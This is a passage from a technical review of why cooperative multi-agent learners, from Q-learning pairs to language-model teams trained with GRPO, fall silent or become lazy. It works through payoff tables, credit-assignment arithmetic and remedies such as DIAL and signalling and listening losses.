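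Some modern methods still fail at the climbing game, which *QSIM* (2026) includes among its tests. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports total returns of 175, 175 and 150 for three methods, and 275 for one that learns optimistically by giving less weight to disappointing results. At 25 rounds per episode, as in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), those totals equal 7, 7, 6 and 11 points a round. The three unsuccessful methods thus stopped at the same stages as the learners of 1998.

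### The climbing game with messages

Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, turned the climbing game into a signalling game by replacing the first agent's act with one of three equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends one of three messages without penalty, and a receiver picks an act. Both receive the same payoff. The payoffs, before the researchers rescaled them to a maximum of 1, were as follows.

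| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The sender and receiver each trained with Q-learning. In many runs, the sender used the same message for states 2 and 3, and the receiver answered it with act 3. Act 3 is the correct response to that message because it earns 5.5 on average, while act 2 earns 3.5. Once the receiver always answers with act 3, the sender gains nothing from using a separate message for state 2. Bhatt and Buro think this vicious cycle keeps the pair from reaching the best code.

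The payoffs also suggest why a new message looks bad to the sender. If the receiver responds to an unfamiliar message at random, sending it in state 2 earns −5.67 on average, while the old message reliably earns 6. The difference is nearly 12 points, even though there is no penalty for sending a message. An untrained receiver can thus discourage new messages much as a penalty on each message does.

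In Bhatt (2020), a thesis with the same title, independent learners found the best policy when the payoff was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the climbing version, only 63 per cent of their acts were optimal, and training for up to a million episodes didn't help. If every run had merged states 2 and 3, the figure would have been 67 per cent. A single learner that controlled both roles found the best policy, so the payoffs were learnable.

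Bhatt also fixed one of the two agents at an optimal policy and trained only the other, which learned its part, held back only by its own random exploration. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments for the joint exploration problem, because the difficulty disappeared when only one agent had to learn, even though the game, the payoffs and the learning rule were unchanged.

The failures also occurred outside the climbing game. Bhatt and Buro repeated the experiment on 1,000 random payoff tables with three states and 1,000 with 32 states. In the hardest tables, a wrong act had nearly as high a payoff as the right act in some state, and a higher average payoff than that act across the other states. Bhatt tested this by starting from the simple matching game and raising the payoff of one wrong act towards that of the right one. Fewer runs reached the best policy as the gap narrowed.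 When he also raised the right act's payoff by the same amount, keeping the gap constant, the decline was smaller.

But a narrow gap also means that the mistake loses little reward. Merging states 2 and 3 in the climbing version earns 7.33 on average instead of 7.67, about 4 per cent less. Even on the three random tables where the algorithms earned least, they averaged around 90 per cent of the maximum. These experiments explain why agents settle for a vague code much better than why they say nothing.

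### A sender that imagines its listener

Bhatt and Buro's remedy changes how the sender chooses its message. For each message m, the sender works out how likely the true state s would seem to a listener that knew the sender's habits:

p(s|m) = p(m|s)p(s) / Σ p(m|s′)p(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. It then sends the message for which this probability is highest. A message that it currently uses for both state 2 and state 3 scores only ½ in either of them, while an unused message counts as 1. The sender therefore tries the unused message, whether or not doing so has earned anything yet. The receiver remains an ordinary Q-learner.

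With this rule, every run of the climbing version reached an optimal policy after around 300 episodes. Nearly all runs on the random tables also reached one. An older optimistic method, which learns faster from good results than from bad ones, reached an optimal policy in 89 per cent of runs with three states and 56 per cent with 32. Bhatt and Buro suspect that optimism helps less here because the sender gets the same reward for every message when the receiver is unresponsive, and so keeps switching between messages.

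The researchers also tried the rule in Treasure Hunt, a grid game in which one agent can see which tunnel holds a treasure and the other can reach it. No pair can earn more than 13 points per episode without communicating. Pairs passed 13 in 5 of 12 runs with ordinary training, in 11 of 12 with the new rule, and in all 12 with extra training losses that push agents to speak and to listen. The reward was the same throughout, so the baseline runs that stayed below 13 had missed a policy that would have earned more. The rule has a built-in advantage in the small games, however, because it makes the sender use the whole channel, and giving every state its own message is always an optimal policy there.

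### Two bits between two robots

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (September 2026), Chauhan and Bera measured how far learned communication falls short of what a channel allows. They built three tasks in a physics simulator. In each, one agent sees a hidden variable with four equally likely values and another agent has to act on it.

In the first task, an aerial drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The two never touch. In the second, two robot arms carry a bar, held by friction alone, to a target that only one arm can see. The researchers removed the bar's position, speed and tilt from the other arm's observations, because that arm could otherwise have followed its partner by watching the bar. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each robot constantly pulls on the other.

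Chauhan and Bera compared a learned sender with an engineered one, which follows a script and names the hidden value with one of four symbols. The learned sender also has four symbols but must discover how to use them. Both can therefore transmit 2 bits per decision, so channel size cannot explain a gap between them. The researchers trained everything except the engineered sender with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They ran 25 seeds of every condition for 15 million steps each. The table gives the average success rate.

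| Task | Unlimited channel | Engineered sender | Learned sender | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle (no contact) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Two arms (partial contact) | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Two humanoids (rigid contact) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

None of the channels helped the humanoids, including the unlimited one. A robot that feels where its partner is pulling already knows what a message would convey, so silence in that task is not a failure. The drone and the vehicle had no source of information except messages, and they learned a code in nearly every run. Seven published methods also succeeded in the drone and vehicle task, with averages between 0.93 and 1.

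With the two arms, the difficult case, the engineered sender raised success by 0.441 over silence, so 2 bits are enough to be very useful. The learned sender raised it by only 0.068, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even the largest advantage consistent with the data, 0.202, is less than half the engineered sender's.

A better method, RIAL, recovered part of the loss. RIAL, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats each message as another action and learns it by ordinary reinforcement. It reached 0.691, clearly above silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. Another method, ST-DRU, had done as well as RIAL with the drone and the vehicle but only matched silence with the arms, at 0.486. Training the agents with a shared critic, a network that estimates future reward for both, didn't help either. The learned sender averaged 0.531 over 11 seeds.

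Chauhan and Bera conclude that physical contact determines how useful a channel is. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the gap between the two senders, because the three tasks differ in many ways besides contact. They hid the bar from one arm to isolate the effect within a single task, but they haven't run the comparison in which that arm can see the bar.

### Starting with a trained listener

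A learned sender could fall short in the arms task because its symbols might be unable to express a useful code, because training might find a code and then lose it, or because training might never find one. To tell these explanations apart, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final networks of the engineered runs. At the start of each new run, the receiver already responds to a four-symbol code, but the sender has never learned to choose a symbol.

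The average rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 7 tied and 2 got worse. The engineered sender still scored 0.079 higher, but a gap that small may be due to chance. Most senders could therefore learn to communicate when the receiver already responded to messages. This fits both the two-state formula and Bhatt's runs with one fixed agent.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Besides the listener, the new runs inherited a trained critic and two arms that could already carry the bar. They also trained for 15 million steps on top of the 15 million in the engineered runs, for twice the total of an ordinary run. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge both confounds and argue by elimination instead. The improved runs show that the symbols can express a useful code and that further training preserves it, so ordinary training must be failing to discover one.

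That argument is sound but incomplete, because agents in an ordinary run have to learn how to carry the bar as well as how to communicate about it. Silent runs and runs with a learned sender both fall into two clusters, one with high success and one with low. A silent pair has no code to find, so its low-success runs must have failed for another reason, presumably because the agents didn't learn to handle the bar. Some of the learned sender's low-success runs may have failed for the same reason. Starting a run with trained motor skills but an untrained listener would show how much of the failure comes from learning to carry the bar and how much from learning the code.

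The doubled budget matters because communication can take a long time to appear, which is also why Chauhan and Bera excluded all measurements from unfinished runs. Until roughly 2 million steps, their senders used effectively one symbol, which counts as silence here. One channel looked like a failure, with a success rate of 0.38, but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is what escape from a saddle point looks like. Nobody has trained the failed runs with the arms for longer, so some of them might also have been slow rather than stuck.

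The successful runs produced very different codes. Chauhan and Bera paired the drone from each seed with the vehicle from every other seed, for 600 combinations. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for pairs from different seeds. Translating one code's symbols into another's recovered only about a sixth of the gap, so the codes differ by more than which symbol stands for which sector.

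### A vehicle that learns to stand still

The silent vehicle scored exactly zero for a different reason. It learned not to move at all, and so lost only the fixed penalty of 0.004 for each of the 160 steps, or 0.64 in total. It could still have guessed without messages. Chauhan and Bera wrote a simple controller that drives to one of the four sectors and can sense the goal from 0.7 metres away, and it succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes. They therefore credit the learned channel with an improvement of 0.740 over guessing, rather than 0.983 over the trained silent policy.

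The reward probably did not favour standing still. The vehicle receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0.35 for each metre of progress towards it. If it starts at the centre of the ring and loses the same amount per metre when it moves away, then by driving to a random sector it loses about 0.14 on average from the progress term and gains about 0.24 from reaching the goal. But a vehicle that has not yet learned to drive straight to a sector almost never reaches the goal, so early in training it has little to gain from moving. Once it stops, it no longer collects the experience it needs to learn that moving can bring more reward. The vehicle could do better without any partner changing, so the joint exploration problem cannot explain its passivity.

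## The view that the training objective favours passive agents

The vehicle's habit of standing still probably came from the way it learned, and the third explanation for silence is similar but applies to teams. A reward measures how well the whole team did, and the learning algorithm has to use that one number to adjust every action of every agent. In doing so, it may credit an agent that did nothing, or give short episodes more weight than long ones. Agents could then become passive even though the reward favours effort.

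### The lazy agent

A lazy agent is a team member that contributes almost nothing while its partners do the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, where they trained pairs of agents in small mazes on a single team reward. When one learner controlled both agents, it found inefficient policies in which one agent worked and the other was idle. The researchers attribute this to exploration. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's random moves get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do less. They compare this to a football team whose weaker player stops shooting because its shots rarely go in.

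Agents that learn separately have another difficulty because each receives the team's reward without seeing everything its teammates did to earn it. An agent may therefore get credit for points that a teammate scored. *Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet* (2021), a survey, attributes laziness to the decent reward an idle agent still receives when its teammates complete the task.

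Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn the team's expected reward as a sum of separate terms,

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂),

where h is what an agent has seen and done so far and a is its next action. Each agent then picks the action that maximises its own term. Over seven tasks, with ten runs of each, this worked much better than a single controller or fully separate learners. It did not always cure laziness, however. In a task named Fetch, the agents carry items across a map, and the best policy is for one to collect while the other returns. On a map with only one corridor, a lazy agent still appeared when the two had separate networks. Agents that shared one network, and received a label for their role, learned the task perfectly.

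A sum of separate terms can even make agents passive. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines a game in which two agents each choose between repairing and doing nothing, in a system with a spare component. In an invented example, the team receives a reward of 10 if at least one agent repairs, minus 6 for each repair. The team therefore gets 4 if one agent repairs, −2 if both do and 0 if neither does. If its partner chooses at random, an agent that repairs brings the team 1 on average, and an agent that does nothing brings it 2. The best-fitting sum captures only these averages, so both agents do nothing and the team gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get from one repair.

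### Eight attempts at the same problem

Many language-model agents train by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard method for them. The policy first attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes the attempt's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

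Training makes every token in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Jha and colleagues applied this to the number-sharing teams, with eight team attempts per problem. Every token a member wrote received the team's advantage. Suppose for simplicity that a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If one of the eight teams succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful team's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed team's is −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38.

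| Successful teams out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight teams fail, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from the problem. The number-sharing teams initially succeeded about 3 per cent of the time. If all problems were equally hard, about 78 per cent of them would produce no success in eight attempts at that rate.

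If the only successful team has an idle member, training reinforces that member's tokens by +2.65, the same as its teammates'. An agent that sends a perfect message in a failed team gets −0.38. Useful and useless steps within one agent's work also get equal credit, which *ProAS* (2026) calls the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

Unearned credit doesn't favour idleness on average, because idle members of failed teams get unearned blame. Jha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that credit and blame cancel out for behaviour common to successful and failed teams. Suppose a member idles in half of its team's attempts, and the team succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts when that member works and 30 per cent when it idles. In a large group, the member's average advantage is about +0.10 when it works and −0.10 when it idles, which pushes it towards working. But the advantage in a single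 attempt varies by about 1 in either direction, so after 100 attempts the average is only about as large as its standard error.

Unearned credit thus makes learning slow and erratic, especially if a member's contribution is small or the episode is long. Zhang (2026) points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that one critical message can turn a 1,500-step episode from failure into success, yet uniform credit gives it the same weight as routine messages. The objective favours passivity only if something also biases the average update towards it.

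A penalty on length can do this, and GRPO magnifies it. In the number-sharing task, a successful team earns 1 − λf, where f is the fraction of its token allowance that it used. If all eight teams succeed, their rewards differ only through f, and the advantage becomes

A = −(f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f).

The weight λ has cancelled out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so lowering λ would not weaken the pressure to use fewer tokens. If all eight teams succeed and seven use equally many tokens while the eighth uses slightly fewer, the eighth gets +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to succeed. At a success rate of 93 per cent, about 56 per cent of groups would contain no failure, and in those groups the agents would learn only to be brief. This puts messages the team can spare at risk, but messages it needs have some protection,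 because a team that fails for lack of one gets −2.65 if the other seven succeed.

### A reasoner that stops reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the training objective itself produces lazy agents. It studies ReMA, a framework in which two language-model agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. A planner breaks the problem into steps and decides when to finish, and a reasoner carries out the steps. The two share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. Sharing weights had helped in Fetch, but agents that share weights can still behave differently if their inputs identify their roles.

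After training, the reasoner often left its turn blank or copied what the planner had written. One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner wrote nothing, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. In a version of the system the researchers had corrected, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoner found both.

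To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change means the turn had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence in the untrained pair, but the reasoner had much less than the planner in the trained pair. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

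Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after it. That is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance, so the change in the reasoner's influence is much better evidence of laziness than the drop in accuracy. Instructions that forbade blank or trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent and restored part of the reasoner's influence. The corrected system reached 78.4 per cent in this comparison and 78.6 per cent in the main results.

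On seven benchmarks, the pair using the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 per cent before training and 52.0 per cent after. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1 per cent, and the corrected pair averaged 58.4 per cent. Training therefore improved the pair overall while its reasoner became idle, but the pair still scored below the single agent. Training also became unstable. The pair's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, and after only 20 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

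### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a single factor in ReMA's objective. The objective divides each turn's contribution by T, the number of turns in the attempt, to stop long conversations from dominating the training. Their theorem compares two attempts that begin identically and end with the same reward, one after T_S turns and the other after a larger number, T_L. Let κ be the ratio of the long attempt's update size to the short attempt's at the turn where they diverge, before the division by T. If κ is less than T_L/T_S, the short attempt has the larger update after the division.

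If one attempt takes 2 turns and another takes 6, the shorter attempt has the larger update unless the longer one's update was at least three times as large before the division. If half of the attempts in a group succeed, successes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1, and the division gives these weights at each turn.

| Outcome | Attempt with 2 turns | Attempt with 6 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.50 | +0.17 |
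| Failure | −0.50 | −0.17 |

Short successes get three times as much reinforcement as long ones, as the researchers intend to show, but short failures also get three times as much punishment. The paper claims that when both attempts fail "the shorter one is penalized less", which contradicts its own formula. The formula compares the sizes of the updates and applies to reinforcement and punishment alike. The paper also mentions an earlier analysis, which found that dividing by the number of tokens favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Dividing by the number of turns should have both effects too.

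The argument therefore needs an extra premise. Suppose the reasoner can either leave a turn blank, which always leads to a 2-turn conversation, or work, which always leads to a 6-turn one. Blank attempts succeed with probability s, working attempts with probability w, and the group's average is m. Before scaling by the standard deviation, the average push is ½(s − m) on a blank attempt and ⅙(w − m) on a working one. If both kinds succeed equally often, both pushes are zero. If blank turns lower the success rate, s is below m and w is above it, so training makes blank turns rarer. Dividing by the number of turns changes how fast this happens but doesn't reverse it.

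However, it can make an established habit hard to lose. If almost every attempt contains a blank turn, s is close to m, so those attempts barely change the policy. The correction has to come from the few working attempts, and each of their turns counts for only a sixth.

The result is different if the length depends on the outcome. Suppose that blank attempts end after 2 turns when they succeed but drag on for 6 when they fail, while working attempts always take 6. Let half of the attempts be blank, with a success rate of 40 per cent against 60 per cent for the rest, so that m is 0.5. The average push on a blank attempt is

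0.4 × ½ × 0.5 − 0.6 × ⅙ × 0.5 = +0.05,

and on a working attempt it is ⅙ × 0.1, or about +0.017. Blank turns now spread although they lower the success rate by 20 percentage points. Without the division, the pushes would be −0.1 and +0.1, and blank turns would disappear.

So the theorem explains laziness only if lazy successes are short and lazy failures are not, or if length and outcome are linked in some similar way. Zhang and colleagues report that conversations with blank or copied turns were shorter on average during the first 20 training steps, but they don't separate successes from failures. The averages also mix different questions, and blank turns may be more common on easy questions. A blank turn also doesn't shorten a conversation directly, since it still counts as a turn and the planner decides when to stop. In the ELLIPSE example, the lazy conversation was no shorter than the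 corrected one.

### What the correction changed

The corrected system, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to ReMA. It drops the division by T. It adds a reward for turns that influence the next turn, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, with a further reward when this helps. Zhang and colleagues then trained versions that each lacked one of these changes. The table gives the accuracy of these versions, in per cent, with the 7-billion-parameter model.

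| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| All three changes | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Keeping the division lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, which supports the researchers' diagnosis. But the version that kept it did better than ReMA on three of them, and on those three the influence reward had a slightly larger effect than the division. AIME24 has only 30 questions and AMC23 has 40, so their gaps of 6.7 and 7.5 points equal two and three questions.

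None of these versions differs from ReMA only in removing the division, and the table shows accuracy, not laziness. The researchers do state that removing the division reduces laziness without eliminating it. They also fine-tuned the model on examples of restarts before reinforcement learning, so some of the corrected system's lead may come from this extra training.

Two of the paper's formulas are puzzling. As printed, the influence score is higher when removing a turn makes the next one more probable, which would reward turns that hinder the next one. This is presumably a notation error. The second formula comes from an experiment in which a separate model scored every turn and training collapsed after 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the scores. But the printed formula adds the score to the ratio of new to old token probabilities, where it would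 barely affect the direction of learning. If the code did the same, the experiment provides little evidence about rewarding individual turns.

### When outputs lose their variety

A language model can decline in a similar way without a partner. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on four tasks, which were a choice between gambles, a box-pushing puzzle, a walk across a slippery frozen lake and an online shop. In the gambling and box-pushing tasks, the agents improved and then collapsed. Their early attempts at the gambling task contained varied reasoning about the options, but later ones repeated a fixed template. The researchers call this the "echo trap". Training makes a rewarded phrase more probable, so the agent writes it more often in the attempts used for the next round of training. A small entropy bonus did not prevent the echo trap.

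The spread of rewards between attempts at the same problem often fell before performance did. In one run on the frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. Wang and colleagues then trained only on the problems with the widest spread. Keeping the top 75 per cent delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. This fits how GRPO works, since attempts at a problem get zero advantage when their rewards are all equal, but the clearest gains came with PPO.

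The agents also tended to drop their reasoning and choose actions directly when reasoning brought no clear gain in reward. This resembles the blank turns in ReMA, where the planner had often already done the work. *RAGEN-2* (2026) is mainly about reasoning collapse. Group-relative training seems fragile in other teams of agents too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method that converged stably where standard multi-agent GRPO diverged.

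Loss of variety can make silence permanent, because if a member stays silent in all eight attempts, comparing them cannot show how much its messages would have helped. But a team can just as well settle into a template that includes sending messages, as the number-sharing agents did with their habit of broadcasting at once. Loss of variety therefore explains why a team stays silent better than it explains why the team fell silent.

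Zhang's 2026 survey lists failures in language-model teams that involve too little activity and others that involve too much. Under a shared reward, a member may contribute little and still collect full credit. A controller that hands out work may come to rely on a single helper, or stop creating helpers once a bonus for parallel work runs out. But agents also pad their messages when a judge scores each message, make redundant tool calls when successful calls earn a reward, and create useless helpers when parallel work earns one. The survey does not measure how common these failures are. Still, they suggest that training objectives do not generally favour passive agents, and that whether agents do too little or too much depends on what the particular objective rewards.

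### Teams in which every member is needed

An idle agent can receive unearned credit only if its team can succeed without it. The number-sharing teams could not succeed without two members' messages, and nearly all their agents learned to send messages despite the uniform credit. Their objective also averaged over all the tokens a team wrote, much as ReMA's averaged over turns, but the agents saved tokens on reasoning rather than on messages.

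More precise credit brought little benefit in a related task. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), speakers with different views of a scene send written messages that help to answer questions about it. When all speakers shared the same credit, they did not become idle. Their messages averaged 48.6 words, and the system scored 34.7. When each speaker's credit depended on what happened if its message was removed, the score was 35.2, but the messages grew to 108 words, far above the budget of 60.

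Teams whose members each hold part of the information also do much worse when they say too little. *TeamGym* (2026) tested teams of GPT-5.5 agents on legal documents. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

The planner and the reasoner did not need each other in this way, because both could see the whole question and the planner could solve many problems alone. A blank turn from the reasoner mattered only when the planner had made a mistake that a second agent might have caught, such as missing the second E in ELLIPSE. The less often the planner makes such mistakes, the weaker the training signal for the reasoner to contribute.

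The robot experiments fit the same pattern. The ground vehicle depended on the drone's messages, and that pair nearly always learned a code. The robot arms often succeeded without messages, so the sender often got credit whatever it sent, and learned messages added little. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that unearned credit was responsible. Unearned credit would still make the joint exploration problem worse, because a sender whose team often succeeds anyway will find it harder to detect the few occasions on which a message helped.

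## What restores communication, and what that shows about the cause

Researchers have found several ways to get silent agents to communicate, and each one also tests the three explanations. If agents begin to communicate after a change that leaves the game's rewards alone, those rewards cannot have made silence the best policy. If helping only one of the two agents is enough, the obstacle was probably that both had to change together. Three results described earlier each favour a different explanation: agents communicated when they shared a reward, senders learned a code when the listener already knew one, and dropping the division by turns reduced laziness. Most other remedies change several things at once, so their results are harder to interpret. Some also lead agents to send informative messages that the receiving agents don't use, which would look like success to anyone who examined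 only the messages.

### Passing gradients through the channel

In 2016, Foerster and colleagues compared RIAL, which learns messages by ordinary reinforcement, with DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning). In DIAL, the sender passes a real number m directly into the receiver's network during training. The receiver's network predicts the reward for each action, and the algorithm traces the error in that prediction back through the message into the sender's network. This shows whether m should have been higher or lower. After training, the agents convert m to a single bit, 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

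The researchers explain the difference with a small game. The sender sees a digit s₁ and the receiver sees a digit s₂, each 0 or 1 at random. The receiver picks an action a, which is 1 or 2, and the team's reward is (−1)^(s₁+s₂+a), which is either +1 or −1. Until the sender and receiver share a code, every message earns 0 on average, so a RIAL sender has no reason to prefer one message to another.

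An invented receiver shows why DIAL does better here. Write z for (−1)^(s₂+a), so that the reward is z if s₁ is 0 and −z if s₁ is 1. Suppose the receiver predicts a reward of kmz, where k is a small number that measures how strongly the message affects the prediction. Because z² is always 1, the squared error of the prediction is

(1 − km)² if s₁ = 0, and (1 + km)² if s₁ = 1.

If k is positive, training reduces this error by raising m when s₁ is 0 and lowering it when s₁ is 1, in every episode, whether the team got +1 or −1. But if k is 0, the message has no effect on the error and the sender learns nothing. The receiver learns to raise k only if m already differs between the two digits. The saddle point therefore still exists under DIAL, but the agents escape it faster because the sender gets a gradient in a consistent direction instead of a reward that varies almost at random.

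DIAL's advantage grew as tasks got harder. In one test, prisoners visited a room one at a time and could leave a one-bit message by setting a light switch. They won if one of them correctly announced that everyone had visited. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that had separate networks did no better than agents without a channel, while DIAL agents that shared one network did best. In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four bits. DIAL solved this task, which RIAL failed to learn.

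RIAL and DIAL used the same rewards, and their trained agents used the same channel. The rewards therefore cannot explain why RIAL failed. But DIAL both makes a code easier to find and gives the sender exact information about how its message affected the receiver's error, whereas RIAL provides only the team's reward. DIAL's success is consistent with either poor credit assignment or the joint exploration problem as the cause of RIAL's failure.

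DIAL also avoids part of the problem. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods effectively treat several agents as one. During training, the channel is a narrow layer inside one large network, and the algorithm needs access to the receiver's parameters, which it lacks if the receiver is a person or another company's agent. DIAL's results show that the networks can represent a good code, but not that two separate learners could find it.

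DIAL is unlikely to produce unused messages, because the sender's messages change only where they affect the receiver's error. However, without noise in the channel, the senders in the switch task produced numbers near the middle of the range, where rounding can erase the differences between them. Foerster and colleagues therefore added random noise during training, which pushed the messages towards two well-separated values, and they found this essential. RIAL can still beat later methods built on DIAL's noisy channel, as it did against ST-DRU in Chauhan and Bera's task with two robot arms.

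### An incentive for each half of a code

Eccles and colleagues kept the agents separate and gave each an extra loss, a quantity that training tries to minimize. One loss encourages positive signalling and the other positive listening. If one agent starts to signal or listen, the other has something to learn from.

A natural measure of signalling is the mutual information between a message m and the sender's trajectory τ, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

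I(m; τ) = H(m) − H(m|τ).

H(m) is the entropy of the messages overall, which is high when the sender uses many messages equally often. H(m|τ) is the entropy that remains once the trajectory is known, which is zero if the sender always sends the same message in the same situation. Maximising the mutual information, I, should therefore produce a sender with a different, predictable message for each situation.

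In practice, maximising it directly gave poor results, and the researchers suggest two reasons. First, the slope of H(m|τ) becomes infinite as the sender approaches complete predictability. With two messages, for example, the slope of the entropy function h(p) is ln((1−p)/p), which grows without bound as p approaches zero. Second, predictable policies are isolated from one another. To swap one message for another gradually, a sender must pass through a point where it uses both equally often, and its entropy there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Pressure to keep entropy low prevents the sender from passing through that point, so it may be stuck with a poor choice of messages.

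The signalling loss avoids both difficulties by asking for a moderate amount of unpredictability instead of none:

L_signal = −λH(m) + (H(m|τ) − H_target)².

The first term has weight λ and rewards overall variety, and the second keeps the remaining entropy near a target. The target was 1.0 in a task with 20 messages and 0.8 in a task with five. Both values are above ln 2, so the sender could move between codes without leaving the region of low loss. This would not work with only two messages, because the sender's entropy would reach ln 2 only if it chose between them at random.

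For listening, the receiver learns a second policy π̄, which predicts its own actions from the trajectory with the messages blanked out, written τ′. The loss compares the two policies across all actions a:

L_listen = −Σ |π(a|τ) − π̄(a|τ′)|.

This loss falls as the messages affect the receiver's actions more. In the two-state game, it equals −|x−y| if both messages are equally common. Minimizing it therefore pushes x and y apart even when the sender is babbling, and once they differ, the sender gains from making p and q differ too.

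Neither loss measures whether the messages are useful. Eccles and colleagues warn that most policies that satisfy the losses do not earn a high reward, and that the problem is worse for listening. For example, suppose a game has four states, four messages and four acts, and the sender already uses a different message for each state. The receiver can fully satisfy the listening loss by answering each message with a different act. There are 24 ways to do this but only one is right, and a receiver that picked one at random would be correct a quarter of the time on average, the same as guessing. The losses are meant only to get the agents using the channel, after which the game's reward has to shape the code.

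### Adding digits and hunting treasure

In the first experiment, a speaker and a listener had to add two handwritten digits. Each saw one digit, the speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener chose one of the 19 possible sums. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1, and the researchers counted a run as good if it ended above 0.2.

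The second was Treasure Hunt, the grid game that Bhatt and Buro later used. At each step, the finder can send one of five symbols to the collector, which would otherwise have to search four tunnels one by one. Whenever the collector reaches the treasure, both agents earn 1 and a new treasure appears. Here a run counted as good if it ended above 13, the highest score in 50 runs without a channel. The table gives the results of 50 runs per condition.

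| Extra loss | Digit sum: good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Helping either agent alone was usually enough to restore communication, as expected if the cause is a joint exploration problem. In the digit task, the researchers repeatedly calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel by making the best use of its partner's current behaviour. Without the extra losses, both possible gains stayed low throughout training. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling loss, the listener's rose first. Few other experiments show so directly that one agent's silence removes the other's incentive to learn.

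These results also suggest that the entropy bonus, which can keep a sender babbling, was not the main obstacle to communication. Eccles and colleagues tried bonuses from 0 (no bonus) to 0.3 in the digit task without the new losses, and no value beat the policy without communication. However, they used only five runs per setting in this search.

The trained Treasure Hunt agents did use their messages. In the run with the median score, the finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and when it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was there about 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced all messages with that symbol from step 100 of the episode, the collector reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. But even successful pairs often stopped at a partial code like this one, which left the collector to search the other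 three tunnels.

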